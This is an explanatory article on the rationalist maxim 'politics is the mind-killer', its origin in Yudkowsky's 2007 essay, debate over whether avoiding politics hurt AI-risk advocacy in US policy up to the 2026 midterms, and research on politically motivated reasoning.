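# The rationalist norm "politics is the mind-killer" and the dispute over its cost in AI policy

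## Who the rationalists are and how AI risk became a political issue

"Politics is the mind-killer" is a maxim of the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from about 2006. It comes from *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, a short 2007 essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, advised people making a point about rationality not to use examples from current politics. Many rationalists came to avoid politics much more broadly. They were also among the first people to worry that advanced AI might wipe out humanity, and from about 2023 legislatures, lobbyists and election campaigns took up the issue. People who share the worry now disagree about how much avoiding politics hurt their cause.

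### The blogs and the institute

Yudkowsky worked on AI before he began teaching rationality. In the mid-1990s, as a teenager, he found the Extropians, a mailing list of technological optimists. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes a passage from about 1998 in which Yudkowsky made it his aim to reach the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, as fast as possible. Two years later he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed its arrival. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that a smarter-than-human machine might not share human values, and the institute shifted most of its research to this problem, which researchers now call alignment.

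Yudkowsky made less progress on AI safety than he wanted. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he had also grown frustrated with how people on his own mailing list reasoned, and he decided to teach the thinking skills he believed AI-safety research would need. Rationality in this sense means forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that serve one's goals, while watching for the mental biases that psychologists have catalogued. From November 2006 he wrote about it on Overcoming Bias, a group blog whose other main contributor was the economist Robin Hanson. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first content on LessWrong, a new community blog, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own. (An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for a neighbouring movement, dates the founding to early March.) The advice about politics was one of the lessons Yudkowsky wrote, and he wanted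 the people he taught to work on AI.

LessWrong was busiest between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak. Around 2013 many of its core members stopped posting. Some were busy with a growing social circle in the San Francisco Bay Area, and others wanted blogs where they could write about subjects without asking whether they fit LessWrong's scope. The best known of these blogs was Slate Star Codex, later Astral Codex Ten, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes a steady decline in 2015 and 2016, which led some people to declare the site dead, and a revival from 2017 under a team led by Oliver Habryka. For several years, therefore, a good deal of rationalist conversation took place where LessWrong's rules about political posts did not apply.

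In December 2012, Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the two agreed that the institute would change its name to avoid confusion. When it announced the new name, MIRI (2013) said that it had passed its rationality work to the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, and would now focus only on research. For the next five years, that research dealt with mathematical problems underlying alignment. MIRI began speaking to the public and policymakers in earnest only in 2023 and 2024.

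Rationalists have no membership list, and the number of people who answer community surveys varies widely. *2022 Survey Results* reports that LessWrong's survey drew 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 186 in 2022. Respondents are self-selected, and nearly half of those in 2022 had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. Claims about what rationalists as a group think or do politically therefore rest on limited survey data, and often on the impressions of people who know the community.

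### Effective altruism and its money

Effective altruism (EA) is a distinct movement that overlaps with the rationalists, and its members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. It grew out of philosophy circles in Oxford and first focused on relieving extreme poverty. Leading members later gave more weight to people who do not yet exist. Because human extinction would prevent all of those lives, avoiding it became a higher priority for them. By 2019, Justen writes, they regarded AI beyond human control as the most pressing threat to humanity's survival in the coming century.

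EA has had far more money than the rationalist institutions. Most of it comes through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, whose main funder is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's leaders were slow to accept the case for AI risk. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, published a cutting critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, and AI risk became an official area for its grants only in 2016. Justen, who discloses that Open Philanthropy also funds the journalism centre where he works, puts the total for AI risk since then at more than $530 million. MIRI had received a little over $14.7 million of this by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

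The two movements share people as well as funds. In a 2014 survey, effective altruists most often said they had first heard of their movement through LessWrong, though by 2024 its share had fallen below 10%. The movements also disagree, most plainly about the AI company Anthropic. Seven senior staff left OpenAI to found it in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Many people close to Open Philanthropy see Anthropic as a cautious company that can do safety research on the most advanced systems and press its competitors to follow. People in Yudkowsky's circle more commonly see it as another firm building the technology it warns against. Moskovitz was a large early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in January 2025.

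Writers on this dispute often refer to "the community", but their claims can be true of one part of it and false of another. A habit that formed on LessWrong is some evidence about Yudkowsky's readers, but weaker evidence about a grant-maker whose colleagues came to the field through Oxford and work on global poverty, and weaker still about Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI. Even regular readers of LessWrong have taken different positions on regulation. Greg Brockman, now the president of OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group in an earlier job and has since become one of the largest donors to the campaign against candidates who want stricter AI laws.

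### The fear of extinction

An artificial superintelligence would outperform humans at practically every intellectual task. Developers train modern AI systems on data rather than writing out their goals line by line, and people who fear extinction argue that nobody can reliably make such a system pursue the goals its makers intended. In their view, a superintelligence with other goals might treat humans as an obstacle, and by then nobody could switch it off. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold the most extreme form of this view. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes their prediction that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment. A much larger group accepts only that the danger is real enough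 to deserve attention. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, together with the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, endorsed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others reject this framing. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society roughly as electricity did, and scholars of bias and discrimination in AI have objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms people already suffer.

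### Laws, lobbying and campaign money in the United States

AI governance is the work on laws, institutions and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. It goes on in many countries, but the dispute about rationalists and politics is mostly about the United States. There, a bill, or proposed law, that passes both chambers of a legislature goes to the president or, in a state, to the governor, who can sign it or veto it. Legislators can override a veto, usually with two thirds of each chamber, but they seldom manage to, so one official can undo a campaign that has already won every vote. Lobbying means trying to persuade officials to support or oppose particular legislation.

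Congress can also preempt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them on the same subject. States have written most of the country's AI-specific rules, so a preemptive federal law with weak requirements would leave less regulation than before. In July 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, and his allies tried to get Congress to pass a moratorium that would have penalised states for regulating AI. The attempt failed by 99 votes to 1, and a second attempt that November, through the annual defence bill, also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order instead. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, and this one relied on lawsuits against the states and threats to withhold federal broadband money. Whether to have one national system or many state ones became a main point of dispute between the rival campaign groups of 2026, according to UA.News' *AI-linked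 committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Those groups work largely through super PACs. A US citizen may give a candidate for Congress only a few thousand dollars per election, but a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Much of the money goes into primaries, the votes in which each party chooses its candidate before the general election, where turnout is low and many candidates are little known. Leading the Future, one such network, favours light federal regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes its main super PAC, two affiliates (Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans), and a nonprofit, Build American AI, which can run advertisements about issues without disclosing its donors.

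Charities have much less room for political activity. MIRI, like many research and education groups, is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, it may not support or oppose candidates for office, and lobbying may be only a limited part of its work, although it can publish policy research and explain it to officials. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, but its donors get no deduction. Staff of either kind can still campaign and donate as private citizens. Because the law requires charities to stay out of elections, a rationalist charity's absence from one is weak evidence of what its founders thought about politics. Better evidence is whether they lobbied up to the legal limit, set up separate bodies that could do more, or gave their own time and money.

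### From a blog post to an election

The main dates are these.

- 18 February 2007: Yudkowsky published his essay on Overcoming Bias. The date comes from a LessWrong reposting of 2011, *[SEQ RERUN] Politics is the Mind-Killer*.
- February or March 2009: LessWrong opened, with the essay among its founding texts.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a subject of ordinary conversation. In the following spring the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* magazine that a pause was too little and that governments should shut the work down. A countermovement that wanted AI to advance faster, and distrusted regulation, formed in the same months.
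- 2024: The first large state AI bills reached governors' desks. Colorado's governor signed one in May, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. In September California's governor vetoed another, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.
- 2025: Leading the Future started in August. Its $125 million came from donors who included Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, followed before the end of the year. It went on to raise $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.
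- 3 November 2026: In the midterms, the congressional elections held halfway through a president's term, Democrats won what Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, call a decisive victory, and both AI networks claimed successes. Two thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, a finding that appears in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

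These dates span nearly twenty years, and for most of that time AI was hardly a political issue. If avoiding politics did harm, most of the harm probably came after ChatGPT, when people who had spent a decade on research and argument needed contacts, experience and allies that take years to acquire. They might have lacked these anyway, since mathematicians and philosophers rarely know many legislators, and some had reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky's essay for keeping away from government. The question is whether a habit meant to protect people's thinking left them unable to act when their own subject became political.

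## What the 2007 essay says, and three rules drawn from it

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky advises against political examples because, he argues, they stir up loyalties that stop readers from following the point.

### The psychological claim

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that, among early humans, taking a side in a political quarrel could get a person killed or rid them of a rival. Wealth, allies, reputation and sex were also at stake. He infers that people evolved reactions suited to those stakes, and that they still react this way when they argue about the minimum wage.

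This argument is missing a step. Danger alone does not make people reason badly, since anyone hunting a dangerous animal has good reason to think clearly about it. Loyalty must also have benefited people more than accuracy did, so that a person who told allies their complaint against a rival was false usually ended up worse off. That is plausible, but Yudkowsky does not argue for it. He calls the evolutionary reasons obvious and cites no research, so the claim depends on separate experiments by psychologists.

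Yudkowsky then uses the phrase "arguments are soldiers" to describe how the bias works. He thinks people who have picked a side defend every argument that favours it and attack every argument that favours the other, without caring whether it is sound, because conceding even one feels like betraying their own side. He adds that scientists who weigh evidence evenly at work can do this too once an issue has a Blue and a Green position, his names for any two political camps.

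### The Nixon puzzle

Yudkowsky's main illustration is a standard puzzle from AI research. Suppose that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not. President Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist?

In classical logic, these premises contradict each other. If every Quaker is a pacifist and no Republican is, then Nixon both is and is not a pacifist, and any statement at all follows from a contradiction. Classical logic is also monotonic, which means that adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion. Everyday reasoning is not monotonic. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, and they withdraw the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. AI researchers developed nonmonotonic logics so that programs could do the same. These logics replace "all birds fly" with a default rule: conclude that a bird flies unless something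 else known rules it out.

The premises about Nixon no longer contradict each other when they are rewritten as defaults. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not. A program that applies the Quaker default first concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican default. If it applies the Republican default first, the reverse happens. The premises therefore support two consistent sets of conclusions and give no reason to prefer either. Penguins are easier because every penguin is a bird, so the narrower rule can override the wider one, but neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subgroup of the other. A designer can make the program sceptical, so that it accepts only what both sets have in common and leaves open whether Nixon is a pacifist, or credulous, so that it picks one set and works from that.

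The same logic problem can be posed without Nixon. Suppose that people in a mountain village normally ski, that people over ninety normally do not, and that Anna is 93 and lives in the village. The logic is identical, but this example is unlikely to provoke strong feelings. Yudkowsky complains that the political version distracts students from the logic and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He guesses that whoever invented it could not resist a dig at the other side.

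He offers no evidence for that guess. The insult also seems mild, since most people of any party are not pacifists and few think worse of anyone for not being one. Still, the example could be distracting. During the Vietnam War, Nixon's opponents used his Quaker background to accuse him of hypocrisy, and a student who remembered that quarrel would have been thinking about it as well as about defaults.

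### What Yudkowsky allows

Yudkowsky calls politics "an important domain to which we should individually apply our rationality", but he objects to using it to learn or discuss rationality unless everyone in the discussion is already rational. He denies wanting the blog to be apolitical, or even to adopt Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Someone whose topic really does involve attempts to ban evolution from school curricula should "go ahead and talk about it". He asks only that the writer not blame the whole Republican Party, even if it is at fault, since some readers may be Republicans who think a few rogues are responsible.

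Yudkowsky is stricter in one sentence, where he suggests that writers whose point is inherently political should talk about Louis XVI, the king whom French revolutionaries beheaded in 1793. This works for a general lesson about how rulers lose control of a reform, but not for the question of whether Congress should pass a particular bill. Yudkowsky does not say how this advice fits with his permission to discuss evolution in schools. The most natural reading is that writers should take their examples for general lessons from history, but may still discuss a current question when it is their actual topic. However, a reader who remembered only the advice about Louis XVI could easily conclude that current politics was off limits.

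The essay belongs to a series of posts also called *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. LessWrong's wiki page on the series opens with a long quotation from the essay that includes the evolutionary claim and the passage on soldiers, but has an ellipsis in place of the advice about examples. The page then describes the series as being about the ways "politics damages our sanity". Someone who read only this page would learn what Yudkowsky thought was wrong with political argument, but not how modest his remedy was.

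### The fable and the posts on regulation

The labels Blue and Green come from an earlier post, *A Fable of Science and Politics*, which LessWrong's index page *Blues & Greens (metaphor)* dates to 23 December 2006. The historical Blues and Greens supported rival chariot-racing teams and murdered one another in riots. Yudkowsky imagines people whose ancestors sealed themselves underground, and who have inherited a dispute about whether the sky is blue or green. Blues also want taxes on incomes and stricter marriage laws, while Greens want taxes on sales and easier divorce. Few citizens combine Blue positions with Green ones, although the positions have no logical connection.

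Yudkowsky then gives six versions of what happens when someone finds a way to the surface and sees a blue sky:

- Aditya, a Blue, takes it as a victory and goes back to end the truce between the factions.
- Barron, a Green, weeps because the universe has joined his enemies.
- Charles, a Blue professor who has always taught that both views are equally valid, decides to block the passage.
- Daria gives up being a Green and assumes that she must now be a Blue.
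- Eddin, a Green, laughs bitterly at centuries of killing over so little, and wonders how to stop the news from causing more.
- Ferris is delighted to learn what colour the sky is, and goes exploring.

Charles is hard to square with the view that Yudkowsky recommends silence, because he wants peace so much that he would hide a fact to keep it. Ferris, whose reaction ends the story, has the healthiest attitude to the evidence, but he does not go back to tell anyone. One early commenter took this as implicit advice. After clear evidence had settled a disputed question for him, he usually told a few of the people arguing and moved on to new questions. He thought some settled issues might remain in dispute because the people who learn the answer leave the conversation. That does little harm when the question is the colour of the sky, but when a government has to choose a policy, those who leave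 let people like Aditya make the choice.

Yudkowsky himself kept writing about politics, publishing *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided* on 3 March 2007, two weeks after the essay. Robin Hanson had proposed shops that could sell products the government had banned. Yudkowsky replied that some poor and badly educated mother of five would buy a poisonous remedy there and die. He meant this as a prediction, which a supporter of the shops could accept while still thinking them worthwhile, but some people took it as an argument for regulation.

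Yudkowsky argues that evidence on a simple question of fact, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection, can properly fall almost entirely on one side. But a policy has many consequences, so even a good one will probably harm someone. People who deny every drawback of a policy they favour are treating those drawbacks as enemy soldiers. He also warns against habitually settling exactly halfway between the two most popular positions, since one policy may be much better than the other.

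In *Blue or Green on Regulation?*, published on 15 March 2007, Yudkowsky returned to the subject. According to wiki summaries that a LessWrong member reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Blue or Green on Regulation?*, he argued that both camps are often right about the harm the other side's policy would do. An unregulated market leaves some people exposed to forces they do not understand, and regulators are fallible and have poor incentives. He thought it sensible to estimate how much regulation each case needs.

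Within a month of the essay, its author had written about regulation twice on the same blog. He had also used a current political dispute to teach a lesson about reasoning, which comes close to what he had advised against. His best defence is that the lesson was about political reasoning itself, though if he had followed the essay literally, he might have used an example from the French Revolution instead.

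### What readers meant by politics

By 2012 the phrase had spread well beyond Yudkowsky's readers. Gene Healy, a vice president of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted it in a newspaper column to support the claim that politics makes people worse. LessWrong members discussed the column in a thread called *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, where they disagreed about what politics was. Healy had complained about people who pick a team and denounce the enemy, but one commenter defended politics as a way to settle conflicts without bloodshed. The commenter objected that people would raid each other's villages without it, and asked what Yudkowsky proposed instead.

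Another member suggested that everyone "taboo" the word, a rationalist exercise in which people stop using a disputed term and say what they mean by it. People gave at least three meanings.

One commenter thought the maxim referred to party loyalty, or attachment to powerful camps, because LessWrong members discussed political principles all the time, usually civilly. Another found this too narrow, because arguments about feminism on the site had broken down fast and bitterly although they had little to do with which party should govern. This commenter blamed the way people tie opinions to their identity.

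Politics can also mean policy questions, such as what a law should require. The member who wanted an alternative to village raids thought the community was mature enough to discuss such questions, including party positions. He proposed a separate area with strict rules, such as anonymous posting by default and a limit of five posts a day. Another member replied that nobody yet knew whether rationalist methods could improve political debate, and that LessWrong was probably the wrong place to find out.

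The remaining meaning of "politics" was manoeuvring for position. One commenter described small groups as informal oligarchies, in which a few people matter and nobody admits it. This commenter wrote that if individuals using power to make a group do what they want was not politics, it was hard to say what was. Another thought the politics that corrupts thinking went on mainly inside the tribe, among people arguing for personal gain.

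Yudkowsky moves between these meanings without saying so. His evolutionary story is about manoeuvring in small groups, the minimum wage is a policy question, and the passage about soldiers describes loyalty to a side. His claim is most convincing about loyalty. A technical question, such as which AI models a safety law should cover, has much less of the problem he describes before the parties take opposing positions on it than after. Manoeuvring also doesn't require party loyalty, and a lobbyist who needs votes from both parties has good reason not to show any.

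### The three rules

Readers have drawn at least three rules from the maxim. The names below are not the rationalists' own.

- The example rule: do not use current political disputes to illustrate a point about something else.
- The topic rule: keep political subjects off a shared forum, or out of its most visible part.
- The abstention rule: stay out of lobbying, campaigns and contests for power.

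Yudkowsky's essay contains the example rule, and the other two do not follow from it. The argument for the example rule is that a neutral illustration would work equally well, so a political one distracts readers for no benefit. This argument fails when politics is the subject, because a writer analysing a bill cannot substitute a neutral topic. Defenders of the topic rule need a further reason, for instance that political threads would drive readers away or crowd out the forum's other work.

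The topic rule also doesn't imply the abstention rule. A forum's moderators could delete every political thread while its members worked as lobbyists. To justify abstention, someone has to argue that the harm to participants' judgement would outweigh what they achieved in politics, or that they would achieve nothing. Yudkowsky makes neither argument in the essay.

However, the psychological claim gives some support to all three rules, so people who adopted the broader ones were not simply misreading him. If loyalty to a side distorts thinking, it should distort a campaigner's thinking at least as much as a student's when reading a textbook. The amount of support depends on how large the distortion is and whether people can guard against it without giving up the activity.

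Four cases show how the rules differ. In the first, a teacher explains base rates, meaning how common something is before considering evidence about a particular case, with an invented questionnaire that flags 99% of gun owners who will go on to shoot someone and 1% of those who will not. If 100 in a million owners are future shooters, the questionnaire flags 99 of them and 9,999 harmless people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged are dangerous. A test for a rare disease would involve the same arithmetic, but when the example is about guns, some students will check the sum more or less carefully depending on what it implies about gun control.

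The other cases are a forum discussion of a ban on teaching evolution, a forum post analysing an AI bill, and a private donation to the legislator who wrote the bill.

| Case | Example rule | Topic rule | Abstention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching base rates with gun statistics | Broken | Kept, since the subject is statistics | Kept |
| Discussing a school ban on evolution on a forum | Kept | Broken | Kept |
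| Analysing an AI bill on a forum | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Donating to the bill's author | Kept | Kept | Broken |

Only the teacher goes against Yudkowsky's advice. Yudkowsky explicitly allows discussing evolution as long as nobody blames a whole party, and that would also allow discussing the AI bill. But the topic rule hinders people who worry about AI more when it excludes the bill than when it excludes evolution, because it keeps them from discussing their own subject in their usual forum. The analyst breaks the topic rule by posting on a forum that has that rule. If the analyst sends the same text privately to a legislator and asks for a vote, the abstention rule applies instead of the topic rule.

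## Evidence on whether politics impairs reasoning

Yudkowsky's essay contains three claims that psychologists have studied separately: people reason worse about politics than about other subjects, skill at reasoning does not protect them, and the cause is group loyalty. Politically motivated reasoning, in the strict sense, means weighing evidence so that it favours one's own political group. The claim about loyalty is the hardest to establish because supporters of different parties also believe different things about the world. Someone who doubts a study because it contradicts what they already believe can look partisan without caring about any party.

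### How people judge evidence that suits them

The meta-analysis *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark and colleagues, 2018) statistically combined much of the research, covering 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. Each experiment measured whether people judge otherwise identical information more favourably when it supports their politics. In a simple design, two groups might each read about a different study of the death penalty, with the same methods but opposite conclusions, and then rate how good the methods were.

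Ditto and colleagues found that liberals and conservatives were biased to roughly the same degree, as their university reported in *Bias is bipartisan, new meta-analysis finds*. This held across political topics, and for scientific findings as well as policy ideas. The result fits Yudkowsky's claim, since he blamed politics itself rather than either party.

However, these experiments do not show that anyone reasoned badly, because two people can have good reasons for rating the same study's methods differently. To find out whether politics causes mistakes, researchers need a problem with a correct answer.

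### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) used a problem of this kind in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. They told some participants that a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and that researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban. The invented results looked like this.

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
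|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime increase or decrease than cities without one. In the table, crime decreased in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban, or about 25%, and in 21 of the 128 cities without one, or about 16%. The cities with a ban therefore did better.

Most people do not work this out. Some look only at the top row, where increases outnumber decreases by about three to one. Others look only at the first column, where the 223 cities with a ban are more than twice the 107 without one. Both shortcuts suggest that the ban made crime worse. The first fails because crime also increased in most cities without a ban, and the second because more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not.

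The researchers swapped the two column headings to make a version in which the cities with a ban did worse. They also made two versions with the same numbers about a medical trial, which showed whether rashes got better or worse in patients who used a new skin cream and in patients who did not. Each participant saw only one of the four versions, so the researchers could compare how people handled the same arithmetic on a political subject and a neutral one.

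In spring 2013, 1,111 American adults took part in the study. They also answered nine questions that measured numeracy, which means both skill with numbers and a habit of using them carefully. Overall, 59% misinterpreted the table, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

On the skin-cream problem, Democrats and Republicans did equally well, and more numerate people did much better. Among people in roughly the top tenth for numeracy, 75% of those given the skin-cream problem answered correctly, compared with 57% of those given the gun-control problem. This is the experiment's most direct evidence that political content makes people reason worse. But the 18-point difference is a rough estimate, because a tenth of the sample is only about 110 people, divided between the two topics.

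The experiment became famous because the difference between parties was larger among more numerate people. People of low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun-control table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it did not. Among people of high numeracy, the difference was 45 points.

Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to stop thinking once they have an answer they like. The shortcuts quickly produce an answer. Participants who like it accept it, however numerate they are. Those who dislike it look for a mistake, but only the more numerate can find it. The experimental results fit this account. When the correct answer suited people's politics, high numeracy made conservatives 21 percentage points more likely to find it and liberals 32 points more likely. When the correct answer did not suit their politics, the advantage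 of high numeracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

If this is right, teaching people to reason may not cure political bias, because better reasoners would be better at defending what they wanted to believe. However, the estimate was imprecise. The partisan difference was 20 points larger among the more numerate, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true increase could have been as small as four points.

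### Attempts to repeat the result

Other researchers soon had trouble finding the same pattern. In 2017, Ballarini and Sloman reported that they had not found it, but a guest post that year on the blog of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that small samples of easily recruited people might miss the effect because such people are not typical Americans.

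Persson and colleagues (2021) then ran a large preregistered replication, committing to their hypotheses and analysis in advance so that they could not try several analyses and report the most striking. Some later writers cite the result as a failure to replicate, but Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, class it as mixed. They list one independent study, with Australian participants, that reproduced the original effect, six that failed to, and three with mixed results, including Persson's.

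Stagnaro and colleagues also ran the strongest test so far, with 2,355 Americans from a panel that uses random sampling to represent the country. One of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. Stagnaro's team reused the numbers from the original table but gave each participant one of five political topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

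Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity. More numerate participants did better whether or not the answer suited them, and the gap was about the same at every level of numeracy. On gun control alone, the gap was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. Kahan and colleagues found the reverse pattern, but the difference between the halves here could be due to chance.

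These results support part of the claim about skilled reasoners. This group made fewer mistakes, so skill gives some protection, but across the five topics they favoured their own side about as much as other people did. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's suggestion, which was only that scientists who are even-handed at work may stop being so in politics. The stronger claim, that people who reason well are more partisan, has not held up.

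The replication by Stagnaro and colleagues gave every participant a political topic, so it cannot show whether people reason worse about politics than about other subjects. It shows that political identity affects who makes mistakes. But if politics makes liberals more accurate on one table and less accurate on another, their average accuracy could be no lower than on a neutral problem.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 American adults problems about both skin cream and gun control. The original pattern appeared when Yu and Opfer sorted participants by their prior views on gun control, but not when they sorted them by party and ideology. This study is weaker evidence because the participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and their average accuracy was about 50%, no better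 than guessing. Yu and Opfer also registered their plan after analysing data from 429 people.

They also showed participants the same numbers on two horizontal lines of equal length, with the share of increases in one colour and the share of decreases in another. Accuracy was 75% higher than with the table, for both guns and skin cream, whether or not the answer suited the participant's politics. Much of the difficulty in this task comes from comparing fractions and has little to do with politics.

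Research on other subjects has not settled the matter. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants favoured invented studies that agreed with their attitude to climate change. More numerate participants interpreted the studies more accurately, but the data could not establish whether numeracy affected this bias. At a psychology conference in June 2025, researchers announced in *Motivated Reasoning* plans to repeat a 2023 study by Bago and colleagues, which had suggested that thinking for longer makes motivated reasoning worse.

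### Loyalty or prior belief

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand object in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments cannot show that party loyalty causes people to respond differently to the same evidence. Researchers can randomly assign the evidence a participant sees, but not the participant's party. Republicans and Democrats already differ in what they believe about guns, taxes and immigration, so either loyalty or those beliefs could explain why they respond differently to a study.

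Prior beliefs can properly affect how someone judges new evidence. Suppose that a reader is 80% sure that a handgun ban reduces crime, and hears of a new study. She thinks there is an even chance that the study is sound, in which case it will report the truth, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, a report that the ban reduced crime should raise her confidence in the study:

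0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 62%

If the study reports that the ban increased crime, her confidence should fall:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

A second reader who is 80% sure that such bans increase crime should draw the opposite conclusions about the same study. Each will think the other is biased, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. This can happen even if neither reader belongs to a party.

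When people hear that a proposal comes from the other party, they expect it to be bad, and attachment to their own party also gives them a motive to look for flaws. Many of the results that Ditto and colleagues combined could have come from either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind* mentions both in its summary of their work.

The experiment with the table is less open to this objection, because participants only had to interpret the numbers in it. Prior beliefs should not change the arithmetic, but they might change how carefully people check it, since most people look twice at a surprising result. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore accounted for participants' existing beliefs as well as their political identity. Participants were 6 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer matched their beliefs. Accounting for these beliefs reduced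 the effect of political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1.

This is the best evidence that loyalty matters in its own right, and it is more convincing because two of the researchers, Tappin and Rand, had raised the objection. It is not conclusive, because people's stated position on a topic is a crude measure of everything they believe about it, and some of the remaining 8.1 points may reflect beliefs that the researchers did not capture. Prior opinion, but not party, predicted the pattern in Yu and Opfer's study, which also suggests an effect of belief rather than loyalty.

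### Paying people to be accurate

Democrats and Republicans often disagree even about simple facts, such as whether inflation fell under President Reagan. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested whether people really believe the answers they give. According to Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), one group in the first experiment only answered the questions. The other also entered a raffle for a gift card, and each correct answer improved a participant's chance of winning.

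The chance of a reward shrank the difference between the parties' answers by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another, according to an early version of the paper quoted in Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013). When the researchers also rewarded people for admitting they did not know, the difference was about 80% smaller than without rewards. Other researchers have found similar effects with questions about the state of the economy, where an on-screen request to answer accurately also reduced the difference.

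Bullock and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is illusory. Some people answered to show support for their side, and others knew they did not know the answer and gave the one their party would like. If a small reward is enough to change their answers, politics has not destroyed their ability to think. But the experiment tested what people knew, which is a different task from reading unfamiliar evidence.

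The same result is less reassuring for online discussion. Yudkowsky complained that people treat arguments as soldiers, saying whatever helps their side. Participants who could answer more accurately for a small reward still gave the partisan answer without one, and people who comment on a forum rarely face consequences for being wrong.

Elections seem to make people more partisan. Nieman Lab reports research by Angelucci, Gutmann and a colleague, who used quizzes from around the 2020 US presidential election. They asked people which of two stories was true. Outside the election period, people were 4% more likely to choose the true story if it favoured their party. In the days before the vote, the figure rose to 11%.

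### The evolutionary explanation

None of these experiments tests Yudkowsky's idea that people inherited their political reactions from early humans. A bias among American adults could be inherited or learned from parents and friends. To tell the difference, researchers might look for it in societies with very different political systems, or in children too young to have learned it. Ditto and colleagues found a similar bias in liberals and conservatives, as one would expect if the tendency were part of human nature or if both camps rewarded loyalty in the same way.

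Kahan and colleagues base their explanation on social penalties that people face today, whereas Yudkowsky thinks people are responding to dangers that have mostly disappeared. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on the law, so that voter loses nothing by being wrong. But friends and colleagues may stop trusting someone whose opinion they consider wrong, and that person can sometimes lose work. Each person therefore benefits from believing what their group believes, even though everyone is worse off when whole populations do this.

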